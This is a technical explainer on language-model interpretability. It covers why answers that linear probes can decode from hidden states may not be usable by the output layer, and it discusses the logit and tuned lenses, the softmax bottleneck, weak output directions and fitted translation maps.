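# Output readiness of hidden states: why information that can be decoded from a language model may be unusable for generating text

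## How a hidden state becomes a token, and what a probe reads

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To choose each token, the model runs a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. Only the last layer's vector goes to the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Researchers often find that a simple classifier, called a probe, can read the right answer from a middle layer's hidden state, even though the output layer would produce a different answer from the same state. Such a state lacks output readiness, meaning that it contains the answer but not in the form the output layer needs.

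*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives a simple example. Venkatesh asked Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, to count the words in lists of ten. It answered 10 when the words were all different, but 8 when the list was "apple" repeated ten times. A linear regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. But when Venkatesh sent the same middle-layer states directly to the model's output layer, the top-scoring tokens through layer 12 were not numbers for either list, even the one the model counted correctly.

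The regression used only 13 prompts, in which the count rises with the length of the list, so it may have picked up the last token's position instead of the count. A larger experiment makes this explanation less likely. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) used 4,320 passages about cats and other animals, varying passage length, spacing and distractors independently of the count. In Qwen3-8B, a linear regression on hidden states averaged over the animal words explained 99.7% of the variance in the count. The output layer, applied to the same averages and restricted to number tokens, was right at most 23.4% of the time. The output layer doesn't normally receive such averages, however. At the last token, where the model normally applies it, its best accuracy using hidden states from any layer was 41.6%.

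### From token to hidden state and back

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". If "cabinet" is a single token, a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, first looks up its embedding in a table. The embedding is a learned vector that serves as the starting state h(0). It has 1,536 entries in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in a 7-billion-parameter one, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026).

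Each layer then computes an update and adds it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + f(h(l−1))

Here l is the layer number, and f, which differs from layer to layer, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the state at "cabinet" can include the fact that the subject was the plural "keys". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Because of attention, f depends on the preceding text as well as on h(l−1), but the formula omits this for brevity. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the state at any depth is a sum of contributions from everything below. This running sum is also called the residual stream.

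After the last layer, L, comes the output step:

z = W norm(h(L))

The final normalization, norm, rescales the vector to a standard size. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. W is the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 150,000 tokens. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. So "are" scores higher than "is" exactly when the normalized state has a larger dot product with the row for "are" than with the row for "is".

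The softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(z/T)

Softmax divides each logit by the temperature, T, raises e to the power of each result, and then divides each of these values by their total. The temperature controls how sharply the model favours the token with the highest logit. If the only tokens are "are", "is" and "were", with logits of 5, 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Halving the temperature changes these to about 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

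The program running the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Deployed systems more often draw at random from the most probable tokens, for instance from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The program adds the new token to the text, and the model converts it to an embedding and passes it through the layers. This process is called autoregressive generation, and it makes a badly chosen token part of the input for everything after it.

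In every layer, attention computes two vectors from each position's hidden state: a key, which is used to compute how much later positions attend to this one, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Later tokens cannot alter earlier positions, so the model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache and reuses them instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. A hidden state therefore feeds the layers above it at its own position, ending at the unembedding, and also feeds later positions through the cache. Information can be useful at later positions without ever taking a form that the unembedding could use.

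The hidden state has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can compute W norm(h(l)) for a middle layer, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out. This method is the logit lens, the simplest of several lenses that map intermediate states to vocabulary scores. The scores may not be meaningful, because W was trained only on the output of the last layer.

### Training and scoring a probe

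A linear probe takes no such shortcut through the model's own output layer. The researcher collects hidden states, attaches a label to each, and fits a new linear classifier. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, did this with short Python programs whose result is a single digit. They recorded the state at the last prompt position after every layer and fitted, for each layer separately,

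softmax(W(l) h(l) + b(l))

where W(l) and b(l) are the probe's own weights and biases and have nothing to do with the unembedding. The classifier had eleven classes: the ten digits, plus one for programs whose answer has several digits, so that an uninformative state did not force it to guess a digit. The programs used for fitting stayed out of the evaluation. Over 96 combinations of model and task, the best layer's probe was right 80% of the time on average, with a range from 44% to 98%.

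When the label is a number, researchers usually report R², the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts. For a yes-or-no property, they often prefer the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases, not on the threshold that separates yes from no.

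A probe's high score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model has written any code, whether its first attempt at a programming task will pass. The probe's AUC on held-out tasks was 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted a divergent kind of response with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866, but an identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses reached 0.72 using only information from the prompts. Most of what the first probe appeared to detect in the large model could therefore be predicted without that model.

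A low probe score does not prove that the information is absent either. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual unembedding. In some runs the model was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same states was about 20% accurate. The states encoded the answer in a form that a linear map could not reliably read. In an ordinary language model, a linear map can always read the model's predicted next token from the final state, because the unembedding is itself linear. Middle layers can still encode it nonlinearly, because the nonlinear layers that follow can decode it.

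### What the probe is free to choose

A linear probe has no more computing power than the output layer. In *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark in which video language models count repeated actions, both are linear maps applied to the same final state, yet the probe recovers the count far more accurately than the model reports it. The difference must lie in the weights. So even when a probe shows that some linear map can read the count, the output layer the model learned in training may be unable to use it.

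A probe learns one task from labeled examples. It chooses among its own two, eleven or twenty labels, whereas the unembedding must rank the whole vocabulary. The property a probe predicts may not correspond to any token. For example, the unembedding matrix W has no row for "this code will pass its tests".

A probe also finds its own direction. In the "cabinet" example, the output layer can separate "are" from "is" only along the difference between those two rows of W, while a probe trained on singular and plural subjects can use any direction that separates them. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both the probe and the model's output through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints. By step 512, the probe was close to perfect on simple agreement, but the model's own preference between the two verb forms was still at chance. The gap is largest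 early in training and later closes on several tasks, so the result is better evidence of the mechanism than of how finished models behave.

A probe can also amplify small shifts in the hidden state. If a property shifts the state by a hundredth of a unit, the probe can multiply that shift by a thousand, subject to any training penalty on large weights. The rows of W have fixed lengths, so the same shift may have little effect on the logits compared with everything else that changes them.

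The last difference is the bias, the constant b(l) that sets where one class ends and the next begins. The output formula above has no such constant. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much this alone can matter. Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which it did in half the cases. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.964. Much of this information also reached the output logits, where the YES logit minus the NO logit had an AUC of 0.887. This margin was mostly higher for valid conclusions, but it favored YES in every case. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

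### Decodable, used, output-ready

We need three terms to describe these cases. Information is linearly decodable if a linear probe can read it from the hidden state on held-out data. It is causally used if changing it in the hidden state changes the model's output. It is output-ready if the model's final normalization and unembedding, with no further layers, give the right token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring one of these properties from another, because tokens read off an intermediate state show at most what can be recovered from it, not what the model uses.

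Information can be decodable from a hidden state without being ready for output, and this is true beyond the counting models. Kaplan applied the output layer directly to the layer 12 state of a 24-layer Qwen model on ordinary prompts. The resulting token was an acceptable substitute for the full model's choice between 0.3% and 1.4% of the time. Inserting one fitted matrix before the same output layer raised this to between 61% and 78%. So for most tokens, much of the information the output layer needed was already present halfway through the model, and a linear map could extract it.

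The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers can persist through the last layer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that in seven models, probes on the last layer recovered the true count in 92% to 98% of cases, while the models answered correctly in 30% to 89%. Even on prompts the models got wrong, the probes were right 85% to 96% of the time. No layers remain after that to make the information usable, so calling it "not yet" ready would be misleading.

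Causal use does not imply output readiness either. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models sums such as "Four months from March is". Shifting the hidden state at the word for the starting month towards that of another month changed the answer accordingly, but mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Steering the last token directly towards a different answer worked mainly in the final third. In the earlier layers, then, the starting month affects the output, but later layers still have to compute the answer from it.

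Adding a vector to a model's hidden states can even steer its output when decoders fail to find the answer. Researchers extract a function vector from a model's activity on examples of a task, then add it to the model's hidden states to make the model perform that task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 pairings of model and task. The logit lens decoded the answer in 61 of them. In five, adding the vector steered the output although the logit lens, a trained lens and a nonlinear probe all failed to find the answer. These cases show that steering and decoding can give different results, but another decoder might find the answer, and a response to an added vector is weaker evidence than showing that the model relies on the same information on its own.

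The forecast of code correctness may well be an example of the opposite gap, where information is decodable but the model never uses it. A probe's score can't show whether the model uses the forecast.

### No settled name

The literature has no single name for the third property, and the closest terms have slightly different meanings. *Learning to Read Out* calls information "natively expressed" once the model's own output layer scores the correct answer above one chosen alternative, which is easier than scoring it above every other token in the vocabulary. Haim and McNamee use "prediction-centric" for the late phase of computation in which the arrangement of hidden states reflects the upcoming prediction. This term describes a range of layers, not whether a particular state produces the correct token.

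*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses "verbalizable" more broadly, for anything that, averaged over many contexts, makes a model more likely to produce a given word now or later. While Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the paper's method detected "halfway" and "done" in the model's intermediate states, though neither word appeared in the output.

Two groups explicitly discuss readiness. Chen and colleagues call a state ready when the model's remaining layers can decode the answer from it after the researcher has removed the original program from the prompt. Those layers may still do a lot of computation, so a state can pass this test and fail the stricter test. In *Depth Exploration for LLM Decoding*, Yang, Sun and Xia (2026) define "token readiness" as beginning at the earliest layer from which every layer's proposed token matches the full model's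 choice. They require the match to persist because an early match sometimes disappears in later layers. They compare tokens with the full model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so a token that Llama-3.2-1B settles on early counts as ready even if it is wrong, like the 8 in the ten-apples example.

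## What the output layer needs that a probe does not

A model with only three tokens is enough to show how an answer can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on the output. Suppose its hidden states have three entries and its unembedding has these rows:

yes = (0, 1, 0)

no = (0, −1, 0)

the = (2, 0, 0)

The final hidden state is (3, 0.1, 5s), where s is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Ignoring normalization, the logits are the dot products of this state with the three rows. A probe on the third coordinate is always right, because the sign of that coordinate gives the answer. But all three rows have a zero in third place, so the logits are 0.1, −0.1 and 6 for either value of s, and "the" has a probability of about 99.5%.

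A later layer could copy the signal into the second coordinate, where the rows for "yes" and "no" differ. It could also remove the first coordinate, which gives "the" its high score. For s = +1, the results are:

| Change | State | Logits of yes, no, the | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.1, 5) | 0.1, −0.1, 6 | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| Copy only | (3, 5, 5) | 5, −5, 6 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
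| Remove only | (0, 0.1, 5) | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| Both | (0, 5, 5) | 5, −5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Copying alone leaves "the" ahead, while removal alone puts "yes" narrowly ahead, but only because of the stray 0.1, and it would do so even when the right answer is "no". A signal of this size needs both copying and removal. A signal above 6 in the second coordinate would beat "the" without any removal. But in a real model, normalization fixes the overall size of the state, so enlarging one coordinate shrinks the others, which is also a form of suppression.

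For a state to be output-ready, the information must lie along a direction that separates the right token from its rivals, which the third coordinate does not do. It must also be large enough after normalization, and the 0.1 lies along the right direction but is tiny next to the 6. Competing tokens such as "the" must score lower than the right token. The information must also pick out a token and not only a concept, a condition the toy vocabulary does not show. A real vocabulary may contain "yes", "Yes" and "yeah", and a state that encodes only agreement may give them roughly equal scores.

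### One inequality for each rival

All these conditions come down to the same inequality. Write x for the normalized final state and w(y) for the unembedding row of the right token, y. That token has the highest logit exactly when

(w(y) − w(v)) · x > 0 for every other token v

Llama-3-8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the correct token must score higher than each of the other 128,255, whereas a yes-or-no probe has to get only one comparison right. Equivalently, every entry of Dx must be positive, where D is the matrix whose rows are the differences w(y) − w(v).

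The rows of D are also the same for every prompt. Saurez and colleagues prove more generally that if a fixed linear map decodes a feature, the relevant part of the hidden state must lie in the same subspace in every context. A researcher can fit one probe for questions in text and another for questions in images, but the model uses the same unembedding for both.

A change to x affects none of the comparisons if it lies along a direction u for which Du = 0. These directions make up the null space of D. Every row of W has the same dot product with such a u. If that dot product is zero, as with the third coordinate in the example, the logits stay the same; otherwise they all change by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. A large model has few such directions, if any, because W has far more rows than columns.

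The output layer does have weak directions, along which even a large step barely changes the logits. Singular value decomposition finds them by splitting the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and giving each one a singular value, which measures how strongly a step along it changes the logits overall. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, the singular values drop to almost zero around the 755th. The number of weak directions depends on the cutoff. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) counted 40 in GPT-2, 96 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and 48 of 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B.

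Weak directions make up between 2% and 5% of the space, so they probably explain only a small part of the gap between probes and outputs. Most directions affect the logits of some tokens. More often, the gap arises because they separate the wrong tokens.

### How weak directions change confidence

A weak direction can still affect the output through normalization. If we apply RMSNorm without its learned constants to the repaired state from the example, (0, 5, 5), "Yes" gets a probability of 72%. If the third coordinate were zero, "Yes" would get 83%. The third coordinate has no effect on any dot product, but it makes the state longer, so normalization shrinks the second coordinate more. This lowers the model's confidence without changing the ranking of the tokens.

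Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way. A neuron here is one unit in an MLP's hidden layer, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. They picked six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that add large vectors but have little direct effect on the logits, and found that these vectors lie almost entirely in the weak directions. They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. When they also held the normalization scale constant, the change was much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of what it had been. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference.

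A different experiment supports this explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the model's usual normalization. These versions had the same neurons, with the same weights pointing into the weak directions, but fixing the top three neurons at their averages barely changed the loss.

These neurons also occasionally change the chosen token. Tighidet and colleagues fixed their activations at the average values while the models completed prompts that begin with a false statement, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 switched from "English" to "Japanese" on this prompt. But the intervention changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither) in only 1% of cases for Phi-1.5 and 0.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's normalization multiplies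 all logits by the same factor, which cannot reorder them, so its few switches must come from the small direct effect that these neurons still have.

### Input directions and output directions

Even the identity of the word a model has just read may not be output-ready. The hidden state starts out as that word's embedding, so a probe can easily identify the word. For the output layer to give the word a high logit, the state would need to align with the word's unembedding row instead. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in several models that learn the two matrices separately, and found that they were largely orthogonal, with a dot product close to zero relative to their lengths. Adding the embedding of "cat" to a state therefore does little to raise the logit of "cat".

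This makes sense because the embedding of "cat" helps the model process a text in which "cat" has just appeared, while the unembedding row helps it predict that "cat" comes next. But unrelated vectors are usually nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Guha's comparison is evidence that the two sets of directions are not aligned, but not that training pushes them apart. It also does not rule out a fixed linear map from one set to the other, which is the idea behind fitted translation maps.

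Some models are tied, meaning they use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Each token's embedding is then also its unembedding row, and its dot product with itself is large, so an early state tends to favor the token the model has just read. Later layers have to outweigh or remove that preference, as with the 3 that favors "the" in the example.

Tied models also often have token embeddings that point in similar directions. Guha calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different tokens, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical in direction, and found one group of models with averages typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in that group are tied. Their unembedding rows must therefore share a direction to some degree, and moving a hidden state along it raises many logits together without separating them much. A hidden state can thus have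 a large dot product with the right token's row and still be far from output-ready.

### A number that the digit rows miss

Usually only a few tokens have a serious chance of coming next, and far fewer directions matter for choosing among them than for choosing among the whole vocabulary. If the candidates are the ten digits, the differences between their rows in the output matrix span at most nine dimensions. The hidden state of Gemma4-12B-it has 3,840 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,831 that cannot separate one digit from another at the output, though they may separate other tokens.

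In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for numbers in those remaining dimensions. They gave the model additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as images. At layer 43 of 48, on the last token of the prompt, they learned a 22-dimensional subspace for each of the four conditions. Replacing a state's coordinates in a subspace with those from another problem made the model write the other problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

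They then divided each subspace in two. Nine dimensions contained all of its overlap with the differences between digit rows, and the other 13 were orthogonal to those differences. When they removed the digit directions from the subspace, swaps succeeded less than 1% of the time. The 13 dimensions still contained the number. After aligning them between two conditions, the researchers could pick out from 20 candidates a number not used in the alignment 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Random 13-dimensional subspaces orthogonal to the digit differences reached 38.3%, so information about the number is spread well beyond the 13 dimensions but is easier to recover from them.

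The 13 dimensions also affect what the model writes, but mostly one token later. Juan and colleagues combined the nine readout coordinates of one number, such as 52, with the other 13 coordinates of a number that shares its first digit, such as 57. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit matched the number that supplied the 13 coordinates. So the model can encode all of 52 while only the "5" is close to output-ready. They found the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

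Calling these dimensions outside the readout means only that the digit rows would not respond to them at layer 43. The five layers that follow can still move information from one direction to another. When the researchers swapped only the 13 coordinates, the model gave the new number's first digit a probability of 14%.

The experiment also shows why a fixed output layer places stricter requirements on hidden states than a set of probes does. A subspace learned on text or images had only 53.2% of the expected effect when used for the same operation in the other format. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the other format raised this to 91.4%. The model arranges numbers similarly in both formats, but along partly different directions. A separate probe can be fitted to each format, whereas the model has to align both with the same ten digit rows in the output layer.

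### The rank limit of the output layer

Even a hidden state in the right form cannot produce every combination of logits, because the output layer computes far more logits than the state has entries.

Take N different contexts and stack their normalized final states as the rows of a matrix X. If each state has d entries, X is N by d, and all the logits together are

Z = XWᵀ

The rank of Z is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, and it is at most d. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which adds at most one pattern, so the rank of the log-probabilities is at most d + 1. For Llama-3-8B, that is 4,097 patterns for 128,256 tokens. If the true next-token probabilities in natural text need more patterns than that, the model cannot match them all exactly, however good its layers are. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, does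 not affect a probe with two or ten classes because the probe has far fewer outputs than inputs.

The bottleneck barely restricts the probability of the most likely token. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that even with two dimensions, a suitable unembedding and suitable states can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. Two dimensions can be enough because, if the unembedding's rows are evenly spaced on a circle, each token has a direction in which its dot product with the state is the largest, and a longer state in that direction gives that token more of the probability.

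Real unembeddings need not be arranged so conveniently, but this may not matter much. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The errors that the bottleneck forces can then fall on unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding never picks those tokens, though they matter somewhat more when sampling from the whole distribution.

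*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tests whether the rank limit prevents trained models from matching their training data. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and counted how often each token came next. He then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, as closely as possible to these counts, choosing the states and the unembedding freely instead of computing the states from text. The fitted logits matched the counts far more closely than any trained Pythia did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. So rank was not what kept the models from matching the data on this sample. The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that each model made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether this rank would be enough for many more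 strings.

### Tokens that can never score highest

A fixed unembedding can also prevent a particular token from ever having a higher logit than every other token. If we add a fourth token, "maybe", to the example with the row (0, 0.5, 0), its row equals three quarters of the "yes" row plus one quarter of the "no" row. The logit of "maybe" is therefore always the same weighted average of the "yes" and "no" logits. An average cannot exceed the larger of its inputs, so the logit of "maybe" can equal the other two when the second coordinate is zero, but it can never exceed both.

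Greedy decoding could choose "maybe" only in a tie. Random sampling could still choose it, with a probability of about 7.5% in the state (0, 5, 5). A linear probe could learn "maybe" from the second coordinate alone, because its biases can make "maybe" the highest-scoring class whenever that coordinate is close to zero.

In general, a token can never score highest if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows (the set of all their weighted averages). In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked 150 public models for such tokens. For each token, they looked for a state that satisfies all the inequalities given earlier, including any biases in the model. A quick search starts from the token's own row. Whenever another token scores higher, the search reflects the state across the boundary where the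 two tokens tie and tries again. If the search finds no such state, a slower exact method determines whether one exists.

None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never get the highest score. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family with 512-dimensional states. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and the rest were nearly all noise. The only two word stems were "erecti", which comes from rare or misspelled English words, and a capitalized Russian form of "preliminary". The translation models could usually produce the same text from other tokens.

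These models had states of at most 1,024 dimensions, and the problem should be even rarer in newer models, which have larger states. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expected no such tokens once the states had more than about 30 dimensions. Trained rows are not random, as the 13 translation models show, but an impossible token is still unlikely to explain a wrong answer from a large language model. It does not explain the ten-apples error, since the same model can answer 10.

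### A cost during training

The size of the output layer may matter more for what a model learns than for what it can express. During training, the error at the output gives one correction for each token's logit. Multiplying these corrections by the unembedding compresses them into d numbers, one for each dimension of the hidden state, and the layers below receive only these numbers from that prediction. Godey and Artzi found that this compression removes 95% to 99% of the size of the correction in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The percentage alone doesn't prove harm, because the lost part consists of changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could have produced.

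The paper measures the effect on learning by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters each. The models have the same layers, but the rank of the output matrix is limited to values between 32 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the final loss of the rank-32 model about 16 times faster. But a lower rank also restricts which probabilities a model can produce, so this experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect on learning.

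Their second experiment comes closer to doing so. They invented a language in which every sequence is one token repeated. A transformer can represent this language almost perfectly with any vocabulary size, but a model with 576-dimensional states learned it less well as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 tokens, the model did not learn the language properly at any learning rate they tried. Given a single token to repeat, it wrote a string of different ones. Every run used the same amount of training text, so a larger vocabulary also meant fewer examples of each token, about 300 at the largest size, which may account for part of the failure.

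## Translating an intermediate state into output coordinates

If a middle-layer state contains the answer along directions that the unembedding cannot use, a researcher can try to map the answer onto directions it can use before applying the output layer. The logit lens skips this step. The tuned lens applies a map trained to predict the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens applies one calculated from the model's derivatives. These lenses can give different tokens for the same state, so a claim that a model "has" the answer by layer 12 depends on which lens the researcher used.

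### The logit lens

Because the hidden state is a running sum, the final state is

h(L) = h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L)

where u(k) is the update from layer k. The logit lens, W norm(h(l)), drops all the remaining updates, as if the model ended at layer l.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Early layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave plausible kinds of words, such as "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". By the middle layers, the model's final output token usually ranked high.

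Multiplying a middle state by W won't necessarily give a meaningful result. If every layer rotated the hidden state, no information would be lost, but the output would be gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. A layer that adds to its input keeps the existing directions unless training favors changing them, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies don't guarantee that the lens will work, and the post warns that it shows only part of what a state contains. In one test, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers.

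Other models are harder to read with the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Tied embeddings alone may not explain this, because GPT-2 also shares its input and output embeddings, yet its early layers almost never favored the input token.

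The logit lens is also biased toward certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's average output. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the smallest they compared, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia differ by only 0.0068 bits. A strange top token from the lens may therefore reflect this bias more than anything in the particular state.

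### The tuned lens

The tuned lens starts from the updates that the logit lens drops. If these don't average to zero, the logit lens leaves out a constant that the output layer relies on, so Belrose and colleagues added one, c(l). They also found that the directions in which hidden states vary most drift from layer to layer, so they added a matrix, A(l), to convert one layer's directions into the final layer's:

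tuned lens = softmax(W norm(A(l) h(l) + c(l)))

Each layer gets its own A and c, while the normalization and W stay as they are in the model. Training starts with A as the identity matrix and c as zero, which is equivalent to the logit lens. It then adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, over about 65 million tokens of text. The lens is trained to match the model's output whether or not that output is correct, so a perfect tuned lens would output 8 for the ten-apples prompt.

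The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, but did worse on layers whose states varied in different directions. So the format seems to change gradually with depth, at least in that model. Fine-tuning changes the format little. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna.

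Researchers still use the method. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), adding a learned linear map before the unembedding raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from about 5–8% to 30–36%. An improvement this large shows that the hidden state's format matters, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with that format.

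### What a map has to correct

Kaplan fitted a matrix to the hidden states at layer 12, halfway through the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. This matrix can make several corrections at once, so Kaplan separated them by trying more restricted maps on the same states. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's distribution, which is easier than matching the model's first choice. The ranges cover different kinds of text.

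| Map before the output layer | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Rotation | 5% to 10% |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 35% to 47% |
| Unrestricted matrix | 61% to 78% |

A rotation changes the directions of vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If layer 12's format differed from the final layer's only by a rotation, rotating the layer 12 states would be enough to translate them. Rotation helps, so the directions do differ, but at least nine in ten tokens are still unacceptable.

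The scale factor, 10.4, corrects for final states being much longer than middle ones. Qwen2.5 uses RMSNorm, which cancels any factor that multiplies its whole input, so the scale factor can have its large effect only if part of the input isn't multiplied by it. The most likely candidate is a constant offset like c(l), which Kaplan's readouts include. If the offset has a length of 10 and the rotated state a length of 1, the offset largely decides the ranking, and much the same tokens rank highest on every prompt. Enlarging the state gives the prompt more influence on the ranking. The unrestricted matrix fits this explanation, since it leaves the length of a typical direction almost unchanged and still works better. So the scale factor probably helps more by changing the balance between the state and a constant than by correcting the state's size as such.

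The unrestricted matrix can also scale directions by different amounts, given by its singular values. The median singular value is 1.01, but the largest is 118 times the smallest. Kaplan reports that the map shrinks a minority of directions by up to fifty times, so it enlarges none by much more than a factor of two. The added scaling therefore mostly suppresses directions, much as "yes" in the three-token example could not get the highest score until something reduced the score of "the".

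The steps are not perfectly comparable, because Kaplan fitted the rotation to make middle states resemble final states but trained the unrestricted matrix to produce the right tokens. Part of the last gain may therefore come from the better training target. The matrix also started as the identity, with every singular value at 1, and trained for only three passes over a small dataset, so its median singular value of 1.01 may partly reflect that starting point.

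Making the map nonlinear hardly helped. Kaplan added a small neural network with one hidden layer, which tripled the number of parameters, and acceptance on held-out text rose from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the limit is the information available at layer 12, not the flexibility of the map. This is probably part of the explanation, because attention in the remaining layers can bring in information from earlier positions, which no map of a single state can do. But the network reached 95.4% on its training data, so it had largely memorized that data. With far more data, a nonlinear map might recover information that the matrix misses.

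### A map fitted on prose fails on code

If one fixed translation connected layer 12 to the output layer, we might expect a map fitted on prose to work on code too. Kaplan tested this with English explanations, Python functions, and bulleted lists of facts extracted from short news passages. The figures are the shares of acceptable tokens.

| Map fitted on | Prose | Code | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
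| Prose | 66.3% | 16.5% | 27.9% |
| Code | 41.9% | 62.2% | 26.1% |
| Extraction | 17.7% | 7.2% | 77.3% |
| All three | 63.5% | 60.6% | 77.9% |

The map fitted on prose loses three quarters of its success when applied to code. But a single matrix fitted on all three kinds of text does nearly as well on each kind as the map fitted on that kind alone. A single matrix could not do this if the same directions served conflicting purposes in prose and code.

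Kaplan interprets this as evidence that a matrix with about 800,000 parameters has room for three specialized translations. There may instead be a single translation, only part of which can be learned from prose. The prose map was trained on just 9,537 token positions. Its weights for directions that matter for code but rarely vary in prose would have stayed close to their starting values, so the map would fail on code even if the correct translation were the same for all text. Testing the combined map on a kind of text absent from its training data would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include such a test.

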